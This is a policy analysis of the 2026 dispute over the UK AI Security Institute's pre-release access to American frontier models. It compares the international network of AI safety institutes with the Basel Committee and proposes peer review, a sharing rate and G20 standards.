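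This cooperation survived the American institute's conversion into CAISI. According to the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account in 2025 of how British and American testers had helped them find and fix weaknesses.

The partnership was between two testing institutes, and the White House office behind the 2026 request had not signed it. The agreement helped the institutes exchange findings but could not oblige a company to supply a model. Press accounts of the dispute do not mention either government invoking it.

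### From Mythos 5.1 to the White House request

American restrictions on foreign access had begun in June, after officials found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, and Anthropic withdrew them from the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report. The controls did not stop British pre-release testing, because UK AISI had already received both models before their release, a British minister told the House of Lords that month (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But they alarmed the Cabinet Office, which ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to the newest models.

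The evidence for what followed varies in strength.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic supplies Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations | Strong: UK AISI's director confirmed it in writing |
| Early September | UK AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release | Strong: the director and the Cabinet Office both confirmed it |
| Reported by 25 September | The Office of the National Cyber Director asks that American testing come first | Moderate: two anonymous sources, then an unnamed British official |
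| Reported on 11 October | The White House drops the request | Moderate: one newspaper, with no American confirmation |
| 12 October | UK AISI is testing the latest models | Strong for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the minister named; weaker for the rest |
| 1 December | UK AISI publishes results for GPT-6.2 Astra | Strong: OpenAI said the testers had a pre-release version |

This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company gave no public reason, saying only that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked it to withhold the model, but they did not yet have confirmation.

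On 9 September Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about it in the House of Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and might also make the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. His officials pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, gave a fuller answer that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had complained on 7 September that the institute took almost two months to answer his request for a meeting and then offered a date when MPs were away. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that “no organisations outside of the US had access to the model”, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. So Anthropic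 had not singled Britain out, but it had made no exception for Britain despite the country's membership of the network and more than two years of partnership with the American testers.

De Zoete also claimed that the institute could still test models that “represent industry-wide capability jumps”, according to Mint. This is weaker than claiming it could test all the leading models.

By 25 September, Politico had reported the request and attributed it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross, who runs that office, was one of the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply.

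The request may not explain the Mythos 5.1 decision. Several later reports describe Anthropic as obeying it, but Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) dates the request to late September, weeks after the model came out. Anthropic may have received an earlier, private request, or been cautious after losing its foreign users in June.

### The reasons on each side

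An unnamed senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to examine new models and secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also said that the developers were American companies and that “this has been our policy with every new frontier model” (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The security reason has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in software endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each extra group with access is another place from which the model or its findings could leak. Security is a less convincing reason to make UK AISI wait, because the institute reports the weaknesses it finds to the developers, whose safety documents credit it with finding several.

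The claim of a standing policy is hard to check. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, Mythos and Fable before release, which fits the policy only if American officials had finished with each model first. Even then, making the British wait can prevent them from finishing their tests before release. Suppose a company finishes a model five weeks before launch and each institute needs three weeks to test it. Both would finish two weeks before launch if they worked at the same time, but the British would finish a week after launch if they had to wait for the Americans.

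British officials feared losing the institute's standing as well as its early warnings. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), they worried that Mythos 5.1 was the start of a trend and that in future only Washington would review the strongest models. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had spent that week at the UN General Assembly in New York presenting Britain as an "honest broker" between countries on AI and pressing for a larger role for the institute. In public, his government played down the effect and said it was working closely with the Americans.

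The request had no published legal basis, but Politico reported that the companies did not object. They had good reason to cooperate, because the US government had cut Anthropic off from its foreign users three months earlier. A British test could go ahead only if the developer agreed and the White House did not object, and neither had promised the network anything.

### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped its request. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, repeated the claim and noted that Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet responded. In a speech at Imperial College London the next day, Narayan said that Britain had been working with the American government and the companies “to retain access” to the most powerful models before release, according to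 The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

"Retain" was a careful word, because ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond the one Anthropic model. Narayan named only one model under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example did not show that those two companies were supplying their models again. The Telegraph's account, as Kommersant relayed it, did cover all three companies.

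British reports, including LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, credited Narayan's lobbying. Narayan pointed to talks at the UN and to a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, he credited the King's event with bringing ministers and executives together and securing the breakthrough. A minister has good reason to thank the King in public, so his remarks are only modest evidence of what changed minds in Washington.

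Two other explanations are plausible. The American officials may have finished examining the models, so the request had served its purpose. Or the administration may have been softening its position more generally. On 9 October its new AI task force had told developers that they must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters took the reversal as another sign of a softer stance.

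### The network's part in the dispute

None of these reports credits the network, or any other member, with helping to change the American position. The network or its members may still have helped, since officials who meet several times a year can raise a complaint privately. But when British ministers publicly listed the people and events that had helped, they left out the network, which their own institute was coordinating.

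The closest another member came to offering support was in June, when the European Commission warned that security was a shared problem and that American measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission was objecting to the export controls, months before the request about British testers.

In its announcement of the British agreement with Australia that spring, DSIT had described the network and UK AISI's bilateral partnerships as the places where the institute develops best practice to share with other countries. It did not describe the network as a way to obtain models. When journalists asked Narayan on 12 October whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States, he replied that “of course we have to work internationally” and that Britain would go further on its own where necessary, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences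 ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

The other members would have had little to cite in any case, because the San Francisco mission statement contains nothing about models that belong to companies. No commitment to the network covered the White House's request for American tests first or its decision to drop that request. The episode therefore cannot count as anchoring, even if British pressure was the only reason the White House changed its mind.

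The episode also does not show that ties between institutes are worthless. UK AISI was in daily contact with Anthropic and other developers, and the companies had reason to want it back because it had a record of finding weaknesses. That probably made Narayan's lobbying easier. But those ties had not prevented the request, and neither government has published anything that would prevent another. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be “clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome”.

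### Testing after October

So far the arrangement has held for OpenAI. On 1 December UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had gone on public sale about two weeks earlier. OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The testers used versions without the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

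The institute had spent five months building the test, a simulated network for an invented company with valuable research to steal, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in 5 hours and 18 minutes, without human help, using about $50 of computing. The simulated company had no human defenders, but the institute still regarded the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). The institute briefed Burnham on the findings before he called for international limits on AI, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used them to warn organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

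The situation with Anthropic is less clear. In December the institute said it also planned to run the test on other companies' models, but gave no date. Burnham had spoken to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a few days earlier. 10 Downing Street was still asking companies to cooperate with the institute, not requiring them to.

Britain also obtained this access for itself. Bloomberg called it “preferential”, and the reports of the reversal do not mention the network's other members. Japan, which wants its own institute to test the latest models, would have to ask the companies, and perhaps the White House, for access, or hope that Britain shares its findings.

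## What does the network lack that the Basel Committee has, and would adding it help?

Britain regained its access to American models by lobbying, because the network gave it no rule to cite or penalty to invoke. Bank supervisors have both, and six features of the Basel Committee might explain why its members are in a stronger position to enforce commitments.

| Feature of the Basel Committee | The network in late 2026 | Effect in Basel | Could the members copy it? |
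|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretariat | None; Britain coordinates | Keeps work going; no sign that it makes members comply | Yes, cheaply |
| Independent members with powers over firms | Only the EU AI Office has powers over developers | Large, but independence alone gives no reason to comply | Only through each country's own laws |
| Numerical standard | None | Made departures easier to see, but also invited evasion | Not for models yet |
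| Published peer review | None | Changed details that officials controlled | Yes |
| Market penalty | None | Probably the main reason countries adopted the standards | Only by members with large markets |
| Decades of contact | Two years | Modest | Only by waiting |

### Staff, contact and independence

Adan and colleagues noted in 2024 that the American and British institutes were doing a secretariat's work, organising meetings and passing on information. When American interest faded, the British carried on, so members have kept meeting without a secretariat. The Basel secretariat serves all members alike, so it cannot explain why Canada earned a better grade than the EU in 2014. But any programme of reviews needs people to send questionnaires and chase late replies. A handful of officials on loan would be enough at first, although even that is a burden for small members. CSIS found in 2024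 that the more established institutes had only 20 to 30 staff each.

The network lacks the Basel Committee's decades of contact among members and cannot copy them. At three or four meetings a year, the Basel Committee would have met roughly 40 to 54 times before its first capital standard, whereas the network's members have met five or six times. Officials also build a reputation among their peers only if they keep attending, and CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. But the Federal Reserve's exit from the climate network suggests that contact does little on its own, so this gap is less serious than it looks.

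The lack of independence and legal powers is a bigger gap. Basel's members send officials who can commit an institution that writes rules for banks. According to CSIS, South Korea's AI safety institute was part of a government-funded electronics research body in 2024 and Singapore's was part of a university centre. The heads of such institutes can promise to use a method, but they cannot promise how their governments will treat a developer.

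The two largest institutes became less independent in 2026. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, UK AISI's new home also houses the prime minister's staff, which leaves the institute more exposed to a prime minister who dislikes its findings. In Washington, NIST followed the president's instructions and added the promotion of American-made AI to its consortium's work. Only a legislature can give an institute the protection that let Yellen refuse McHenry in 2017. The House bill to write CAISI's role into law would be a start.

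### A number for conduct

Supervisors can calculate a capital ratio from a bank's accounts, but AI testers have no comparable measure. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, compared the position of policymakers to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or a definition of a car. Models also improve so fast that a pass mark would soon be out of date.

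Unlike banking regulators, the network has no agreed measure, but the Basel Committee's members also had no agreed definition of capital until the late 1980s. The network's members could begin with a number that measures their own conduct instead of the models.

Suppose the members promised to send one another a summary of every model test within 60 days. A hypothetical member that tested 20 models and shared 12 summaries would have a sharing rate of 60%. Like the capital ratio, this rate would be easy to calculate and easy to manipulate. The member could run 20 quick tests on public models, share all of those summaries and report a rate of 32/40, or 80%, while still withholding the same eight. This would be cosmetic compliance in Chey's sense, so reviewers would have to ask about the eight withheld summaries.

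### Peer review

Published peer review is the most useful feature the members could copy soon. Basel's reviewers had a long, detailed text to check rules against, and the network now has a short one in the best practice document of July 2026. A team from three institutes could examine whether a fourth wrote down the purpose of a test beforehand, tuned the prompt without seeing the final questions, and recorded its settings. The team could then publish a grade with the institute's reply.

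Secrecy makes reviewing an AI institute harder but not impossible. Basel's assessors managed with summary statistics on European banks, and an institute's reviewers could likewise see its method and list of tests without seeing how a model had broken into a network.

The Basel record also gives reason to expect little from such reviews. The Committee began them in 2012, about 23 years after American regulators adopted the Accord, so the reviews cannot be the reason countries adopted it. They worked best on details that officials could change themselves. CAISI's staff can change how they record a test, but they could not have resumed publishing in the summer of 2026, because the instruction to stop came from the White House.

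### A penalty for governments

CSIS suggested a market reward for developers, modelled on American crash-test ratings. The US government rates new cars with up to five stars, and manufacturers advertise good scores because buyers care about safety. AI companies could similarly tell customers that a model had passed an institute's tests. But this would put pressure on companies, whereas the Basel standards work partly because a government's failure to apply them hurts its own banks abroad.

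The closest equivalent in AI would be conditional recognition of tests. A jurisdiction that requires independent evaluation could accept another member's test in place of its own if that member's institute had passed a peer review. American developers would then have a reason to want CAISI to publish its methods and submit to review. CSIS has warned that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions could be prohibitively expensive, so recognition might save them a good deal of money.

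The EU could do this most easily, since it already regulates developers, and Australia might follow if its planned law passes. The risk of US retaliation is serious. CAISI has instructions to resist burdensome foreign rules, and in June 2026 the United States showed that it could cut foreign users off from a model.

### Four weaknesses in the comparison

The network is much younger than the Basel Committee, which took about fourteen years to reach its first capital standard, so the network's first two years prove little. Its guidance on testing, published twenty months after the launch, compares reasonably well with Basel's early paper on dividing up supervision. But on Basel's timetable the network would agree its first firm standard around 2038. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports UK AISI's warning that on the current path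 AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, although the institute is "highly uncertain" about the pace. If the warning is right, the members need a standard sooner than that.

Without an agreed measure, the network can't set a numerical minimum for AI like Basel's 8% capital requirement, but its members could still accept duties to test, share and submit to review. Those duties would be enough to make a government's departure visible.

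The most damaging objection concerns concentration. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that the leading models and most of the computing power are in the United States. Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* quotes a British minister's figure that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power. In 1987 the United States needed a common standard to restrain Japanese banks, and Japan was on the Committee. American AI developers' main foreign rivals are Chinese, and China is not in the network. A strict standard among the ten members would restrain American companies but not their Chinese rivals.

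American banks lobbied for looser rules, but AI developers may lobby for some rules, which would lower the government's gain from departing. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports that the leading American companies have increasingly asked for global coordination on safety. The companies risk little by asking, though, until a government drafts a rule that would cost them money.

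Basel standards probably spread mainly through market power, because banks needed access to New York and London. If so, copying the Basel Committee's meetings and reviews would not give the network the same influence. The EU would also matter more to the network than its modest part in the joint tests suggests, because of its large market and its law. Reviews would still help once countries had adopted a standard.

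### What became of the advice of 2024

Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of members. Countries with established institutes would vote, countries with newer programmes would join working groups without a vote, and companies and research bodies could observe. They thought Chinese institutions might fit as observers, or China itself as an associate. They also wanted shared funding, with contributions eventually set by a formula based on factors such as the size of each member's economy.

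The members have adopted none of this formally. The British and Singaporean strands of the joint tests came closest to the temporary working groups the paper proposed. Adan and colleagues also urged members to agree on the contents of a good company safety framework, the document in which a developer explains what precautions it will take as its models grow more capable. The members' guidance so far is about how to run tests.

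The paper advised against asking developers to give the whole network access to unreleased models, and later events were in line with this. It argued that the information was too sensitive and that the network had no means of making companies comply. It suggested that companies cooperated with the American and British governments partly because they were based in those countries and so were easier to pressure. The advice was sensible in 2024, and it helps explain why the network had no standing in the dispute over British access two years later.

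CSIS did better as a forecaster. It recommended that members meet about every six months and take a common approach to testing methods, and they have roughly done both. It also recommended a list of the specific risks they would test, but they have not published one. It said that influence should go to the members that contributed most, and it expected those to be the Americans and the British. By that rule, the United States had lost its claim to leadership by 2026, and Britain was the natural coordinator.

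CSIS gave Washington a selfish reason to take part. Any practices the network agreed on would fall mostly on American companies, and the United States would have a seat alongside the EU AI Office. CAISI's promise in 2026 to advocate for American interests in the network shows that this reason still mattered to Washington after the change of president. Neither paper recommended that members review one another's conduct, the Basel feature that would now help the network most.

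### The UN and the scientists

In July 2026, Finlay proposed linking the network's institutes with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers that all 193 member states set up by resolution. The panel had just published its first assessment. She hoped that together they could settle what to measure and how, with a wider range of countries involved. She cited as a precedent the International Civil Aviation Organization, which governments founded in 1944 to replace differing national rules.

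The link would help with legitimacy, since the panel answers to states that the network leaves out, including China. A request from the panel for comparable results could also give the institutes a deadline. But it would put little pressure on a government that kept its results secret. The aviation precedent depends on airlines having to land in other countries, where officials can inspect their aircraft, and AI has no equivalent.

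The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a more ambitious appeal on 21 September, described in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Its 22 signatories asked developers for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when models crossed set thresholds. AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the measures they wanted as binding, but the appeal itself is not binding and sets no thresholds.

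About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower request on 13 October. They wanted an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. They also said such models should at first have no connection to outside networks. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

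The scientists' proposal is closer to a Basel standard than anything the network has agreed, because an inspector can check whether a test machine has an outside connection. The scientists addressed organisations that test these models as well as their developers, and several institutes do such testing. The members could adopt the containment rule for their own laboratories without asking a company or the White House, and then review one another's compliance.

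### Britain's plan for the G20

In his September speech to the UN General Assembly, *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) took the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis as the model for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He said governments had agreed on principles "which everyone implemented at home in a way that was right for them". He hopes to conclude the Manchester Compact at the summit on 27–28 November 2027.

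10 Downing Street lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public must be confident that AI is a force for good. The first three could become standards, but the last is an aspiration that nobody could check.

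Burnham's claim that the 2008 approach worked is partly right. The G20 gave regulators political backing, and the Basel Committee's members agreed on Basel III by 2010. But governments were free to implement the rules at home, which let them delay, and in 2025 the Financial Stability Board still found implementation incomplete. In 2008 the G20 could also leave the details to a committee with more than thirty years of practice, whereas in AI the drafting has fallen to UK AISI alone.

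One clear advantage of the G20 over the network is that both the United States and China belong to it. A standard that also covered Chinese developers would give the United States something to gain, as the 1988 Accord did by covering Japanese banks. But the guardrails put duties mainly on developers. Unless governments also had a duty to share findings and accept review, a member could sign the compact and keep its test results to itself.

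Britain's own position weakens the plan. Its officials told AI leaders that they expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law. Without such a law, it cannot compel developers to provide that visibility.

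### Would firmer duties drive the United States out?

Trump's remarks in September 2026 strongly support the objection. He told the General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence" and repeated his view that fears about it were a hoax, according to The Journal. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has also dismissed the need for international guardrails. Given his position, CAISI's staff could hardly accept new duties, and the United States could leave the network simply by no longer attending.

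The banking record is less discouraging. The Fed left the undemanding climate network but stayed on the Basel Committee, where it had more to gain, even though the Committee publicly grades how members apply its rules. The AI network's members would therefore do better to pair any new duty with a benefit that American officials value, such as recognition of CAISI's tests abroad, than to keep weakening the network's texts.

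The other members would also lose less from an American exit now than they would have in 2024, since CAISI took no part in the largest joint test and its draft guideline is public. An exit might still do harm if American companies took it as a signal to stop cooperating with foreign testers.

### A smaller group without Washington

CSIS observed that the network worked by consensus or by opting in, because its members had not agreed on any other arrangement. Some members could therefore accept firmer duties among themselves while the United States stayed in the network on the present terms. Nine members have already run a test without the United States. Britain and Australia have signed a bilateral agreement, as have Canada and South Korea.

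There is political interest in such a group. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore and the European Commission's president signed the September appeal, so half the network's members had top-level backing for shared standards. In April Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said the country would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that the loss of Anthropic's Fable model in June caused a major panic among non-American thinkers on AI. Chatham House argued for allies to share capability that none of them could fund alone.

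The earlier invented example suggests that a review would do more for such a group than for the full network. The small member departed from the standard once the large member stopped sharing, because its reasons to comply then totalled only 5, against a gain of 6 from departing. A peer review that detected every departure would raise that total to 1 × 8 + 1 = 9, and any chance of detection above 62.5% would be enough to make the small member comply. The same review was not enough to make the large member comply. Small governments that care about their standing with one another can hold each other to a standard that none of them could impose on the United States.

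As a practical first step, Britain, Australia, Canada and South Korea could merge the two existing pairs of agreements into one text, add the sharing rate and an annual published review, and invite others to sign. The group could pool incident reports, testing software, and results on open models, including Chinese ones.

It could not supply the strongest closed models, which is Britain's main reason for hesitating. Britain did not sign the September appeal, and Burnham's claim to be an "honest broker" rests on his description of Britain as "America's closest ally". Britain's institute has the largest budget of the likely members and the best access to American developers. If it promised to share what it learned with the others, the companies and the White House might reduce that access. A duty to share only findings about open models and the institutes' own methods would avoid most of that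 risk, but would leave out the findings that the other members most want.
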